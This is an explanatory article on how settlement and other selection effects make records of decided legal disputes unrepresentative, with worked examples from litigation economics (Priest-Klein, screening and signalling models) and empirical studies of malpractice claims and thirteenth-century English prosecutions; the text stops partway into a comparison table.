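# Selection effects when models learn only from disputes that reached a decision

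## What is missing from a record of decided disputes?

Most legal disputes end without a ruling. People drop them, settle them privately or never take them to court. A statistical model trained on court decisions learns only from the rest. Selection is the process that determines which members of a population enter a record. When the recorded cases differ from the unrecorded ones, a model can be accurate on the record but still be wrong about disputes in general.

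A decided dispute is one that ended in a ruling by a court or other decision maker, with or without a trial. A tried case is a decided dispute that went to trial. A settled case is one that the parties ended by agreement, so there is no ruling on who was right.

The records that AI developers keep are also selective. Preference data, in which people mark the best of two or more model responses, cover only the comparisons people made. Red-team logs, which record deliberate attempts to make a system fail, cover only the attacks testers tried, and incident databases cover only the harms that somebody noticed and reported.

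### From an accident to a published opinion

When a delivery van knocks down a cyclist and breaks her wrist, she has a grievance, but it becomes a claim only if she blames the driver and asks for money. Many people in her place never ask. If she asks and the van's insurer pays, the dispute ends without reaching court. If the insurer refuses, she will probably want a lawyer. In US injury cases, the lawyer usually takes a share of whatever the client recovers (a contingent fee), so a small claim is a poor investment even if it is sound. Researchers draw this attrition as a pyramid. In one textbook version, 1,000 grievances lead to about 700 claims, 100 hired lawyers and 50 court filings.

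Filing creates the first public trace of the dispute, which consists of a complaint setting out her allegations and a docket, the court's running list of events in the case. The defendants can then ask the judge to end the case early. In a motion to dismiss, they typically argue that her allegations would not entitle her to anything even if they were true. In a motion for summary judgment, they argue that the evidence leaves no real factual dispute for a trial to resolve. A judge who grants either motion for the whole case decides the dispute without a trial. If the defendants never respond, the plaintiff can win by default.

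Some rulings dispose of only part of a case. In *Settlement as Construct*, Alexander, Dahlberg and Tucker (2024) used language models to label the docket entries of 346,916 federal civil cases. About 12% of the cases had more than one disposition, meaning an event that ends a claim, a party's involvement or the whole suit. About 84% of those cases included a settlement or a voluntary dismissal. If a judge dismissed the cyclist's claim against the delivery company and she then settled with the driver, the record of decided disputes would include only her claim against the company.

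A plaintiff can settle at any point, and the terms usually stay private. The docket may show only a notice that she has dismissed her own suit. That notice can look the same whether she received $40,000 or gave up.

If the parties don't settle, a jury may return a verdict, usually without giving reasons. Trial judges seldom write opinions detailed enough to be useful as training data. Hylton and Kim (2023), in *Trial Selection and Estimating Damages Equations*, give several explanations: trial courts handle far more cases than appellate courts, juries make many of the decisions, one trial court's decision does not bind another, and custom is against it. Appellate opinions do describe the facts, the parties and the legal issues at length, so researchers rely on them. But a defendant who loses at trial can post a bond to delay payment during an appeal, and the parties can still settle before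 the appellate court rules. The few cases that reach an appellate decision enter a legal dataset only if the court publishes its opinion where the dataset's builders collect it.

### How much is missing

A record of decided disputes leaves out the cases that settled, which Klerman and Lee (2025) estimate in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* at around two-thirds of US cases. The usual estimate was once nearly all cases. George Priest and Benjamin Klein, whose 1984 model of which disputes reach trial is still the field's starting point, saw that about 1% of US cases went to trial and inferred that the other 99% settled. Klerman and Lee explain that this inference fails because judges resolve many cases on motions, without a trial or a settlement. Alexander and colleagues traced the 95% figure that law firms and legal reference sites repeat and found that it rests on the same mistake.

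*What is the Settlement Rate and Why Should We Care?* (Eisenberg and Lanvers, 2009) also estimates a settlement rate of about two-thirds, based on some 3,300 cases from two federal districts, one in Pennsylvania and one in Georgia. It shows that the rate depends on what the researcher wants to measure. A researcher who treats settlement as a sign that the plaintiff got something will count differently from one who wants every case that closed without a final adjudication.

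Such choices greatly change the figures for the federal dockets. Alexander and colleagues found a settlement or a voluntary dismissal in 57% of their cases. Adding the courts' own administrative codes raised the figure to 63%, while counting only cases with an explicit sign of agreement cut it to 30%. The 292,911 cases in which they detected exactly one disposition ended as follows.

| How the case ended | Share | Did a court decide the dispute? |
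|---|---|---|
| Settlement, with a sign of agreement | 29.5% | No |
| Voluntary dismissal only | 25.9% | No |
| Other dismissal | 22.7% | Unclear |
| Transfer to another court | 8.5% | Not in this court |
| Dismissal on an early motion | 5.8% | Yes, sometimes only on jurisdiction or venue |
| Summary judgment | 4.1% | Yes |
| Default judgment | 2.6% | Yes, without a contest |
| Administrative closing | 0.5% | No |
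| Trial | 0.4% | Yes |

The four rows that are plainly rulings add up to about 13%, and trials are about 3% of those rulings. If every "other dismissal" were also a ruling, the share of decided disputes would rise to 36%. Applying that range to the pyramid's 50 filings gives roughly 6 to 18 decided disputes for every 1,000 grievances. The two sets of figures come from different decades and different courts, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

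The share of suits that end in a settlement or voluntary dismissal also varies widely by subject and district. Alexander and colleagues found that it was 75% to 80% for single-disposition suits over wages, disability access, copyright and consumer credit, but around 15% or lower for suits over prison conditions. Prisoners' suits will therefore tend to be overrepresented, relative to wage suits, in a collection of federal rulings. One district in West Virginia resolved about 77% of its cases by settlement or voluntary dismissal, while one in Tennessee resolved only 27% that way.

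A settlement rate of two-thirds may well be too low for an injury claim like the cyclist's. New York requires contingent-fee lawyers to file a closing statement for each case. *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City* (Helland, Klerman and colleagues, 2017) reports a settlement rate of 84%, based on the statements from 2004 to 2013. Very few of the cases ended on a motion.

Settlement can filter out far fewer cases outside the United States. Klerman and Lee, citing a 2022 comparison of the largest economies by Yun-chien Chang and Klerman, put settlement rates there at often 20% or lower. Chang and Hubbard (2021) point out that most empirical tests of litigation theory have used American data, and they describe the United States as having high settlement rates and high litigation costs. Findings about the effect of settlement on American records may therefore not apply to a model trained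 on judgments from a country where few cases settle. All of these rates are based on filed cases, so they exclude disputes in which no one sued.

### Population, sample and selection

The population is the set of disputes that a model's user cares about, such as all road-accident claims in one state. The sample is the subset recorded with an outcome. X stands for the features of a case, such as the type of injury, the amount claimed and the court. Y is the outcome, here 1 if the court rules for the plaintiff and 0 if it rules for the defendant. The selection indicator S is 1 if the case is in the sample and 0 if it is not.

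The input X should contain only what somebody could know before the ruling. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) reports that only 12 of 171 papers actually predicted court decisions. Many of the others used the text of the judgment, including the verdict, to "predict" the verdict.

The court never ruled in a settled case, so Y means the ruling it would have given if the case had gone to a decision.

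Statisticians, following Donald Rubin, sort missing data into three kinds according to what drives S.

Outcomes are *missing completely at random* when S is independent of X and Y. A court that digitised only files whose docket numbers end in 7 would lose about nine-tenths of its outcomes this way. A model would have less data to learn from, but the missing files would not bias it. Hylton and Kim accept that settlement could work this way but think it unlikely in general.

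Outcomes are *missing at random given X* when S depends on the features but, once those are known, not on the outcome:

P(S = 1 | X, Y) = P(S = 1 | X)

Suppose an insurer settles most claims under $20,000 to save on legal costs, without looking at their merits, and fights most of the larger ones. Small claims will be scarce in the record, but those that reach a ruling will be typical of small claims. If X includes the amount claimed, selection is ignorable, meaning that once X is known, whether a claim reached a ruling carries no further information about the outcome.

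Outcomes are *missing not at random* when S still depends on Y after X is known. This usually happens because the parties know something that X leaves out. Suppose the van has a dashboard camera and the insurer's staff have watched the footage. They tend to pay when it shows the driver at fault and contest the claim when it does not.

Numbers help here. Imagine 1,000 claims with identical X, of which a court would decide 600 for the plaintiff. If the insurer settles 600 of the 1,000 without regard to the footage, the 400 decided disputes will include about 240 plaintiff wins, or 60%, which is the correct rate. Now let the insurer use the footage, and settle 500 of the 600 claims it would lose and 100 of the 400 it would win. Again 400 decided disputes remain, but plaintiffs win only 100 of them. By Bayes' rule:

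P(Y = 1 | X, S = 1) = P(Y = 1 | X) × P(S = 1 | X, Y = 1) / P(S = 1 | X) = 0.6 × (100/600) / 0.4 = 0.25

A model trained on the record estimates P(Y | X, S = 1), which is 25% in this example, but its user usually wants P(Y | X), which is 60%. More decided disputes of the same kind would only make the 25% estimate more precise. A researcher needs information about the settled cases to detect the gap, and Hylton and Kim note that these data are rarely available outside a few areas such as medical malpractice, where insurers keep records of the claims they settle.

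### Two things to predict

So far, Y has been a ruling. But a forecaster can predict either how a court would rule if it decided the cyclist's case (a ruling forecast) or how the case will actually end (a disposition forecast). The cyclist weighing an offer needs a ruling forecast, because what she can expect from a judgment sets the least she should accept. An insurer setting money aside needs a disposition forecast and some idea of the settlement's size, because the case will most likely settle.

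Settled cases have no ruling for a model to learn from, but they can still be used if the model forecasts how a case will end and counts settlement as one possible outcome. Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*. They sampled 102,721 civil cases from state and federal courts in 12 US states and trained a model to predict, at each new filing, the probabilities of a plaintiff win, a plaintiff loss and a settlement. Plaintiffs lost 44% of the cases, won 22% and settled 34%. Keeping the settled cases in the sample removes much of the selection between filing and ruling, though disputes that never reached a court are still missing.

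The 34% figure probably undercounts settlements. Lera and colleagues count a settlement only where the record identifies one, and they count a dismissal that ends the case as a plaintiff loss. Some of those losses are probably private settlements where the record shows only a notice of dismissal. This may be why 34% is close to the 30% that Alexander and colleagues found by counting only explicit signs of agreement.

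A good disposition forecast doesn't yield a ruling forecast either, even if we drop the settlement probability and rescale the other two. In the dashboard-camera example, a forecast of 60% settlement, 10% plaintiff win and 30% plaintiff loss would exactly match how the 1,000 claims end. Rescaling gives 10/(10 + 30), or 25%, which is P(Y = 1 | X, S = 1) again, but the cyclist's chance in court is still 60%.

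Some datasets mix the two targets in a single label. *ClassActionPrediction* (Semo, Bernsohn and colleagues, 2022) collected about 10,800 US class actions, which are suits that one person brings on behalf of many, and labelled each a win or a loss for the plaintiff. It counted all settlements (48.64% of the cases) as wins and all uncontested dismissals (42.23%) as losses. The remaining 9% or so includes the suits that a judge dismissed on the defendant's motion. A model trained on these labels learns mostly to tell settlements from uncontested dismissals. That might help a law firm choose which cases to take, but a 70% chance of a "win" in this sense does not mean a 70% chance that a court would rule for the class.

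## Which disputes does theory say will reach a decision?

A trial costs both sides money that they could save by settling. If they agreed on what a court would do, they could find a payment that left both of them better off than a trial. Economists therefore explain trials by disagreement about the likely outcome. In some models, both sides make honest errors about the same facts, while in others, one side knows something that the other doesn't. The two kinds of model predict that different disputes will reach a court decision.

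Most of these models assume that every dispute ends in either settlement or trial. *The Priest-Klein hypotheses* (Lee and Klerman, 2016) keeps that simplification, leaving out rulings on motions. The predictions below are therefore about tried cases and apply less directly to the larger group of decided disputes.

### Two noisy estimates of the same case

Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, represent each dispute as a point y on a line, where points further right mean worse conduct by the defendant. The legal standard is another point, L. The plaintiff wins at trial if y is at or to the right of L, and loses otherwise. The positions of y and L therefore determine who would win, and the only uncertainty is the parties' own. Klerman, Lee and Liu (2018), in *Litigation and Selection with Correlated Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, give the example of a road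 accident in which y is the driver's speed and L is a speed limit of 30 miles per hour.

Neither side knows y exactly. The plaintiff estimates it as yp = y + ep and the defendant as yd = y + ed, where the errors ep and ed are independent draws from a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero, with standard deviation σ. The estimates can differ even though both sides have read the same witness statements, because the driver may remember a glance at the speedometer and the cyclist may have seen the van coming.

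Each side knows that its estimate may be off, and converts it into a probability that the plaintiff will win:

Pp = Φ((yp − L)/σ) and Pd = Φ((yd − L)/σ)

Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its centre, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(−1) is about 16%. Pp and Pd are both estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning, so an optimistic defendant has a low Pd.

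The parties then compare a trial with a settlement. J stands for the damages, and Cp and Cd for what a trial would cost each side. Bp and Bd are the costs of bargaining to a settlement, which Priest and Klein write with an S. The least the plaintiff will accept is Pp × J − Cp + Bp, and the most the defendant will pay is Pd × J + Cd − Bd. If her minimum is above the defendant's maximum, no settlement suits both and the case goes to trial. Writing C for the two trial costs together and B for the two bargaining costs, the condition for a trial is:

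Pp − Pd > (C − B)/J

Suppose that damages are $100,000, a trial costs each side $10,000, and bargaining is free. The two sides' combined trial costs are then 20% of damages, so a trial happens only if the plaintiff rates her chance of winning more than 20 percentage points higher than the defendant does.

If the plaintiff's estimate falls on L and the defendant's falls one standard deviation to its left, the plaintiff puts her chance of winning at 50% and the defendant puts it at 16%. She won't take less than 40, the defendant won't pay more than 26, and they go to trial. If both estimates move two standard deviations to the left, they are as far apart as before, but the plaintiff puts her chance at 2.2% and the defendant puts it at 0.1%. That two-point disagreement is much too small to outweigh the cost of a trial, so the case settles.

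Disputes also settle when the defendant is plainly in the wrong. Suppose σ is 5 miles per hour. If the van was doing 50, the cyclist might estimate 55 and the driver 45, but both are practically certain that she would win, and both would accept any payment between about 90 and 110. If the van was doing 30, the same errors produce estimates of 35 and 25, so the cyclist puts her chance of winning at 84% and the driver puts it at 16%. Close cases go to trial because ordinary errors can lead the two sides to predict different winners.

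Economists call this a divergent-expectations model. Plaintiffs and defendants both estimate the plaintiff's chance of winning, and their errors average zero. But disputes usually go to trial when the plaintiff's estimate is too high and the defendant's is too low, so in most trials both sides have overestimated their own chances.

### Five hypotheses and their proofs

Priest and Klein supported their conclusions with graphs and simulations. Lee and Klerman supplied proofs 32 years later, but first had to work out exactly what the claims were. The table lists the five main hypotheses and how each fares under the model's own assumptions.

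| Hypothesis | Claim | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Trial selection | Tried cases are not a random sample of disputes | Proved |
| Fifty-percent limit | As both sides' errors shrink towards zero, the plaintiff win rate at trial approaches 50%, if the stakes are equal | Proved |
| Fifty-percent bias | The win rate at trial is closer to 50% than it would be if every dispute went to trial | True for very small errors, otherwise only for some distributions of disputes |
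| Asymmetric stakes | The side with more at stake wins more than half of trials | Proved for the limit |
| No inferences | The win rate at trial reveals nothing about the law or the people who apply it | False in general |

The trial selection hypothesis is the most secure of the five, because it also holds in nearly every rival model. The exception Klerman and Lee know of is a model that Helland, Klerman and Lee (2018) built for the purpose in *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, after finding that New York settlements closely resembled trial awards.

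An example shows why the limit is fifty percent. Suppose disputes follow a bell curve with centre 0 and standard deviation 1, and L is at 1. If every dispute went to trial, plaintiffs would win only 16% of them. Cases half a unit to the right of L, which the plaintiff would win, are 37% as common as cases half a unit to its left. At a tenth of a unit the figure is 82%, and at a hundredth it is 98%. Two cases at equal distances on either side of L are equally likely to go to trial. As the parties' estimates improve, only cases very near L still produce enough disagreement for a trial. Cases the plaintiff would win are almost as common there as cases the defendant would win, so the plaintiff win rate approaches fifty percent.

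Lee and Klerman's proof of this argument works for any distribution of disputes that is bounded, positive and continuous, and they show that the parties' errors need not be normally distributed or independent of each other. But the result describes a limit as those errors approach zero. Nobody can observe that limit, because parties who made no errors would never disagree and there would be no trials to count.

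The fifty-percent bias hypothesis is weaker and concerns the observable world. It cannot hold if plaintiffs would win exactly half of all disputes, because no trial win rate could then be closer to 50%. When the parties' errors are large, Lee and Klerman can guarantee it only by assuming that the distribution of disputes is both symmetric and log-concave (roughly, single-peaked with thin tails), and they show that neither property alone is enough.

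Unequal stakes pull the win rate away from 50%. Imagine a surgeon who would pay 100 in damages after losing a malpractice trial and lose another 100 in reputation. The patient stands to gain only 100. If α is the plaintiff's stake divided by the defendant's, and J is now the defendant's stake, the condition for a trial becomes:

α × Pp − Pd > (C − B)/J

With α = 0.5, J = 200 and the same trial costs, even a patient who is certain of winning will reach trial only if the surgeon puts the patient's chance of winning below 40%. Surgeons will settle many cases that they might well lose, and win most of the ones that remain. A patent holder who sues can instead have more at stake than the defendant, because a ruling that the patent is invalid would also end its claims against every other infringer.

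Priest and Klein thought the limit was a good approximation to American litigation because they overestimated the settlement rate. The lower actual rate implies that the parties' errors are much larger than they thought. Klerman and Lee also fault Priest and Klein's estimate of (C − B)/J, which was set at one-third because lawyers usually took a third of the winnings. If a lawyer takes a third whether or not the case settles, the fee doesn't make a trial more expensive for the client than a settlement. The fee also doesn't measure the defendant's costs.

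Critics have also questioned the model's assumptions about bargaining. Priest and Klein assume that disputes go to trial only when no settlement could suit both sides, but people who could both gain from a deal sometimes lose it by holding out for better terms. The parties in the model also don't share their evidence. Game theorists object that two rational people who started from the same beliefs and shared their evidence honestly would agree, and so would always settle. Lee and Klerman reply that it is unclear what would make both sides reveal their evidence truthfully.

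The formulas for Pp and Pd contain another simplification. A plaintiff who knows that good claims are rare should discount a favourable estimate of their own claim, but Priest and Klein's plaintiff doesn't. Gelbach (2013), in *The Reduced Form of Litigation Models and the Plaintiff's Win Rate*, regards this as a mathematical error, while Lee and Klerman treat it as an assumption that the parties know nothing about the distribution of disputes. The limit results hold under either interpretation.

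### When one side knows more

In the early 1980s, while Priest and Klein were developing their model, Ivan P'ng and Lucian Bebchuk developed a different explanation. In their screening models, one party knows how strong the claim is, and the other knows only how common strong and weak claims are. The uninformed party makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the informed party accepts it or goes to trial.

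Suppose damages are still 100 and a trial still costs each side 10. Half of all claims are strong, with an 80% chance that the court will find the defendant liable, and half are weak, with a 20% chance. If every claim went to trial, plaintiffs would win 50% of them.

Suppose that only the defendant, like the insurer with the dashboard camera, knows whether the claim is strong or weak. It expects a trial to cost 90 if the claim is strong (80 in damages and 10 in costs) and 30 if it is weak. The plaintiff cannot tell, so she has to make the same demand either way.

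| Plaintiff's demand | If the claim is strong | If the claim is weak | Her average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Settles for 30 | Settles for 30 | 30 |
| 90 | Settles for 90 | Trial, worth 20 − 10 = 10 | 50 |
| More than 90 | Trial, worth 80 − 10 = 70 | Trial, worth 10 | 40 |

She demands 90. The strong claims settle, the weak ones go to trial, and plaintiffs win 20% of trials.

Now suppose the plaintiff knows whether the claim is strong and the defendant makes the offer, with the same claims, court and costs as before. A plaintiff with a strong claim won't take less than 70, while one with a weak claim will take 10. Offering 70 settles every claim, at a cost of 70 each. Offering 10 settles the weak claims and sends the strong ones to trial, where each costs the defendant 90, so the average cost over all claims is 50. Offering nothing sends every claim to trial, at an average cost of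 60. The defendant therefore offers 10, and plaintiffs win 80% of trials because only strong claims are tried.

In this model, the disputes that go to trial are hopeless claims rather than close cases, because a defendant who knows that a claim is hopeless has the best reason to refuse a demand. In Priest and Klein's model, the parties would settle such claims.

The result also depends on the mix of claims, and a small change in that mix can leave no decided disputes. If fewer than a quarter of claims were strong, the uninformed plaintiff would do better to demand 30, and every case would settle.

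Keith Hylton described the general pattern in 1993: the better-informed side usually wins more often at trial. *Any Frequency of Plaintiff Victory at Trial Is Possible* (Shavell 1996) shows that the screening model can produce any win rate at trial, and that the settled cases could have had any other win rate if they had gone to trial. In the earlier version, where only the defendant knows whether the claim is strong, suppose the chance of winning a strong claim falls from 80% to 60%. The plaintiff now demands 70 instead of 90. Strong claims still settle and plaintiffs still win 20% of trials, so the verdicts don't reveal that the win rate if all disputes went to trial has fallen from 50% to 40%.

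#### Offers that carry information

Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde introduced signalling models to the study of litigation. In these models, the informed party makes the settlement offer, and the other side tries to infer from it what that party knows. *An Asymmetric Information Model of Litigation* (Hylton 2000) analyses a version in which defendants know whether they took proper care, plaintiffs don't, and courts sometimes err.

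Hylton's formulas apply to the example if half of the defendants were careless and the court decides wrongly 20% of the time. Careless defendants offer 70, and plaintiffs accept. Careful defendants offer 10, and plaintiffs refuse three times out of four. Plaintiffs have to refuse that often because if they always accepted 10, careless defendants would offer 10 as well. A plaintiff gets 10 on average whether she accepts the low offer or goes to trial, so she has no reason to change how often she refuses. Again, all of the trials involve weak claims and plaintiffs win 20% of them, but a quarter of the weak claims now settle.

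When claims vary continuously in strength, the chance of a trial falls smoothly as the claim gets stronger. With informed defendants, and q as the plaintiff's chance of winning, the formula that Gelbach takes from Klerman and Lee's version of the model is:

P(trial) = 1 − exp(−(1 − q)/K), where K is the two sides' trial costs divided by the damages

In the example, K is 0.2, so a claim with a 20% chance of success would go to trial 98% of the time, compared with 63% for a claim with an 80% chance. Selection here is gradual, whereas a screening offer divides the claims at a cutoff.

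Hylton concludes that plaintiffs will generally win fewer than half of trials when defendants know more than plaintiffs and courts err equally often in both directions, unless the stakes are low and most defendants were careless. Disputes go to judgment only if some defendants took care and others didn't. If everyone had taken care, plaintiffs would know that a low offer was honest and accept it, and if nobody had, a low offer wouldn't fool them.

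Hylton finds that the plaintiff win rate may fall even when courts become more likely to find careful defendants liable. Careless defendants may respond by settling more often, which leaves a larger share of careful defendants at trial.

### When both sides know something

Real disputes rarely fit a model in which one side knows everything. In Klerman, Lee and Liu's example, a dismissed employee who sues for discrimination knows more about how her supervisor treated her, and the employer knows more about how her work compared with her colleagues'. Each can also learn a good deal of what the other knows.

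*Litigation with Symmetric Bargaining and Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Friedman and Wittman, 2003) models a dispute in which both sides have noisy information. They bargain through the Chatterjee-Samuelson procedure, in which each side secretly submits a figure to a third party. If the plaintiff's demand is no higher than the defendant's offer, they settle at the midpoint. Otherwise they go to trial.

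In the basic version of their model, as Gelbach sets it out, each side receives an independent signal between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the plaintiff's true chance of winning is the average of the two. If a trial costs each side a fraction c of the damages, with c between zero and one-third, the case goes to trial when the plaintiff's signal exceeds the defendant's by more than 6c − 1. At c = 0.1, the cost used in the other examples, the case settles only if the defendant's signal is at least 0.4 higher than the plaintiff's, so 82% of cases go to trial. Many deals fail because each side shades its bid to get better terms. At c = 0.25, only about 12.5% of cases go to trial.

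Klerman, Lee and Liu return to Priest and Klein's setup, where the two sides' information is correlated because both are estimating the same speed. They replace efficient bargaining with either take-it-or-leave-it offers or secret bids, and they let plaintiffs drop claims that aren't worth taking to trial. Close cases still go to trial more often than extreme ones in most of the outcomes they find.

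The win rate is less stable. If the plaintiff makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, she settles nearly all the cases she would probably lose, along with those she is very likely to win. The remaining cases moderately favor her, so she wins more than half of them. If the defendant makes the offer, plaintiffs win less than half. This is the opposite of the screening example, in which the side making the offer did badly at trial because it knew less. With secret bids, the win rate can be 50% if both sides have the same costs and bargain equally hard, but it can be far from 50% if one side is more aggressive.

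In their 2025 review, Klerman and Lee interpret these results as showing that the 50% limit holds under both bargaining procedures, given reasonable assumptions. The 2018 article is more cautious, describing the 50% prediction as sensitive to how the parties bargain and to the model's parameters. The limit holds because, as both sides' information improves, trials still concentrate near the legal standard, where neither side has a built-in advantage. The limit is a weaker claim than a prediction that the win rate in any actual court will be 50%.

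Gelbach shows that accurate information isn't enough to produce a 50% plaintiff win rate at trial, even when the parties follow Priest and Klein's rule for going to trial. Suppose the two sides correctly agree about almost every dispute, and settle. In a few disputes, the plaintiff puts her chance of winning at 90% and the defendant puts it at 10%, so they go to trial. In an equally small group, the beliefs are reversed and the parties settle. If the defendant's estimates tend to be better, so that the true chance lies three-quarters of the way from the plaintiff's figure to the defendant's, plaintiffs win 30% of trials. They still win 30% if only one dispute in a million goes to trial. If plaintiffs would have won 40% of all disputes, selection has moved the win rate further from 50%. Priest and Klein get their result because errors in their model are balanced around the legal standard,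 and accuracy alone doesn't guarantee that balance.

The theories predict different plaintiff win rates as trials become rare. Waldfogel (1998), in *Reconciling Asymmetric Information and Divergent Expectations Theories of Litigation*, points out that divergent expectations should push the rate towards 50%, while one-sided information should push it towards 0% or 100%, because the informed party goes to trial only when it expects to win.

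The two forces may operate at different stages of the same lawsuit. Before an American trial, each side can demand evidence from the other in a process called discovery. Chang and Hubbard (2018), in *Does the Priest and Klein Model Travel?*, note that broad discovery should remove much of the information gap by the time of trial. Judges rule on early motions to dismiss before discovery. One-sided information may therefore do more to determine which disputes end in early rulings, and honest disagreement may do more to determine which reach trial. Waldfogel's data fit this account.

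### What a win rate can reveal about the law

Suppose a legislature lowers the speed limit from 30 to 20 miles per hour. Accidents at 30, which used to be close cases, become clear wins for the injured person and settle. Accidents at 20 become the close cases that go to trial. If trials involve only the closest cases, plaintiffs win about half of them both before and after the change. This is the reasoning behind the no-inferences hypothesis, and it also means that a high win rate for defendants doesn't necessarily show that the law favours them.

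Klerman and Lee (2014) reply in *Inferences from Litigated Cases* that selection is only partial. The earlier arithmetic, with disputes on a bell curve centred on 0, shows why. When L is at 1, the plaintiff's cases, which lie to the right of the standard, make up 27% of the cases half a unit from it on either side. If the law moves towards plaintiffs and L falls to 0.5, their share rises to 38%. Among cases only a hundredth of a unit from the standard, the same change raises the share from 49.5% to about 49.8%. The no-inferences hypothesis is therefore nearly right if courts hear only the very closest cases. But trials happen because the parties' estimates are imprecise, and that imprecision also lets cases from further away into court.

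When only one side knows how strong a claim is, the win rate at trial can also reflect a change in the law. If a new rule raises the chance of success from 20% to 30% for weak claims and from 80% to 90% for strong ones, the informed defendants in the screening example still settle the strong claims and contest the weak ones, so the plaintiff win rate at trial rises from 20% to 30%. Klerman and Lee find that, under a wide range of plausible conditions, a large enough legal shift in plaintiffs' favour raises their win rate at trial enough to detect in a reasonably sized sample. Changes in damages are harder to infer from the win rate because they can move it in either direction.

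In a paper revised in 2016, Gelbach answers that the conditions are harder to defend than they look. He gives an example with three kinds of claim in which the law improves for plaintiffs but their win rate at trial falls. As before, the chances of success are 20%, 50% and 80%, only the defendant knows which applies, damages are 100 and a trial costs each side 10. Under the old law, each kind makes up a third of claims. The new law turns most of the weak claims into better ones, and the effect on the win rate depends on how much better they become.

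| | Old law | New law, weak claims become strong | New law, weak claims become middling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak claims (20%) | 4 in 12 | 1 in 12 | 1 in 12 |
| Middling claims (50%) | 4 in 12 | 4 in 12 | 7 in 12 |
| Strong claims (80%) | 4 in 12 | 7 in 12 | 4 in 12 |
| Plaintiff's best demand | 90 | 90 | 60 |
| Claims that go to trial | Weak and middling | Weak and middling | Weak only |
| Win rate if every claim went to trial | 50% | 65% | 57.5% |
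| Win rate at trial | 35% | 44% | 20% |

In the last column, middling claims are so common that the plaintiff gains by cutting her demand to 60 to settle them. Only the weak claims go to court. A researcher who relied on verdicts would conclude that the law had turned against plaintiffs.

Klerman and Lee rule this out for the screening model by assuming that a more favourable law makes each stronger kind of claim more common relative to each weaker kind. In the last column, strong claims become less common relative to middling ones, which violates that assumption. For Priest and Klein's model, they assume a log-concave distribution of disputes. Gelbach objects that a normal distribution meets this condition but a Student's t distribution with 50 degrees of freedom does not, even though the two look almost identical on a graph. Nobody measures "case quality", which is an abstraction, so it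 is hard to see what evidence would show which distribution it follows. Lee and Klerman themselves report that a shift in plaintiffs' favour can lower their win rate at trial when both sides know the distribution of disputes and estimate their own case very accurately.

The two sides disagree about whether a change in the win rate at trial reliably indicates the direction of change in the win rate across all disputes. Neither shows that the two rates are equal. Gelbach's example shows that this inference can fail, but not how often it does. Counting settlements would help researchers detect the failure. In the last column, the share of cases that go to trial falls from two-thirds to one-twelfth, so a researcher should suspect that the earlier and later verdicts come from different kinds of claim.

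Win rates are also poor evidence about which model is right. Gelbach proves that a generalised version of Priest and Klein's model, in which stakes and costs may vary from case to case, can reproduce the pattern of beliefs, trials and outcomes in any of the other models. It can therefore fit even the screening example. To tell the models apart, a researcher needs information about the stakes, the costs or the cases that settled.

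## How do settled cases differ from decided ones in practice?

To find out whether settled cases differ from tried ones, researchers need to know how strong the settled cases were, but no court ruled on them. Most studies rely on win rates at trial, which are weak evidence. A few researchers have found better records: insurers' files that doctors could review, medieval verdicts that juries gave after the parties had settled, and confidential reports of what defendants paid.

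### Malpractice claims reviewed by doctors

In *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (2006), Studdert, Mello and colleagues drew random samples totaling 1,452 closed claims from five American insurers. Physicians spent an average of 1.6 hours on each file and scored from 1 to 6 how sure they were that a medical error had caused the patient's injury, with 4 or more counting as an error. They found an error in 889 claims and an injury without error in 515.

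Of the claims involving error, 91 (10%) ended in a trial verdict, compared with 117 (23%) of the claims without error. Insurers were therefore more likely to go to trial over a weak claim than a strong one, which made the tried claims unrepresentative. Errors had occurred in 63% of all 1,404 claims but in only 44% of the tried ones.

Plaintiffs won 39 of the 91 tried claims with an error and 11 of the 117 without one, or 24% of the tried claims overall. The paper's overall figure is slightly lower, at 21%. If the tried claims in each group were typical of that group, plaintiffs would have won about 31% of all claims had every one gone to trial.

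The true figure may well be higher, because insurers could also choose among the claims that did involve an error. Patients with such claims were paid 77% of the time out of court, compared with 43% at trial. Perhaps insurers paid the claims they expected to lose and fought the ones with some weakness that the error score didn't capture. In *When Tort Resolutions Are "Wrong"*, Studdert and Mello (2007) suggest another explanation, that injured patients fare poorly with juries. They found that a trial verdict was the strongest predictor that a claim with merit would go unpaid. We can't tell from the files which explanation is right, because no jury heard the claims that insurers paid out of court.

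The reviewers could also see how each claim had ended. Since plaintiffs lost most of the trials, hindsight may have made the tried claims look weaker than they were, which would exaggerate the gap between 10% and 23%. A second doctor reviewed a tenth of the files and agreed moderately well with the first about errors. Their kappa score, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.63 overall but only 0.42 for missed or delayed diagnoses. Medical error is also not quite the same as legal negligence, though Studdert and colleagues think the two are very close.

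*Settlement Out of Court*, an earlier economic study of malpractice claims, also found that plaintiffs won less often at verdict than in settlement, but received more when they did win. It attributes both differences largely to selection. In its simulations, making trials 30% cheaper for both sides cut total litigation costs by only 3%, because more claims went to a verdict. A change in the cost of trials can therefore change which claims enter the record of decided cases, even if doctors treat patients the same way as before.

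### Juries that ruled on settled cases

In thirteenth-century England, victims or their relatives prosecuted much of the crime themselves, and they could abandon a prosecution in return for payment. From 1239, royal judges often sent the accused to a jury even after such a settlement. Nobody had to present a case, because jurors were local men who were expected to know the facts already.

One such prosecution reached the judges in Bedfordshire in 1247. John son of Benedict told them that he no longer wished to prosecute Ivo Quarel and two other men. The jurors reported that the parties had settled, but also that Ivo had struck John on the head with a hatchet in a quarrel over fishing and then framed him as a burglar. Ivo had to promise the king forty marks, or about $40,000 in 2011 money.

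*The Selection of 13th-Century Disputes for Litigation* (Klerman 2012) analysed 240 prosecutions from 1239 to 1263 for which the rolls record both the verdict and how the prosecution ended. Juries found the accused guilty as charged in 82% of the settled cases and 37% of the tried ones. (The 2025 review by Klerman and Lee reverses these two figures.) The table compares these figures with shares for the malpractice claims, calculated from Studdert and colleagues' counts.

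| How the case ended | Malpractice claims | Share with a medical error | Medieval prosecutions | Share guilty as charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
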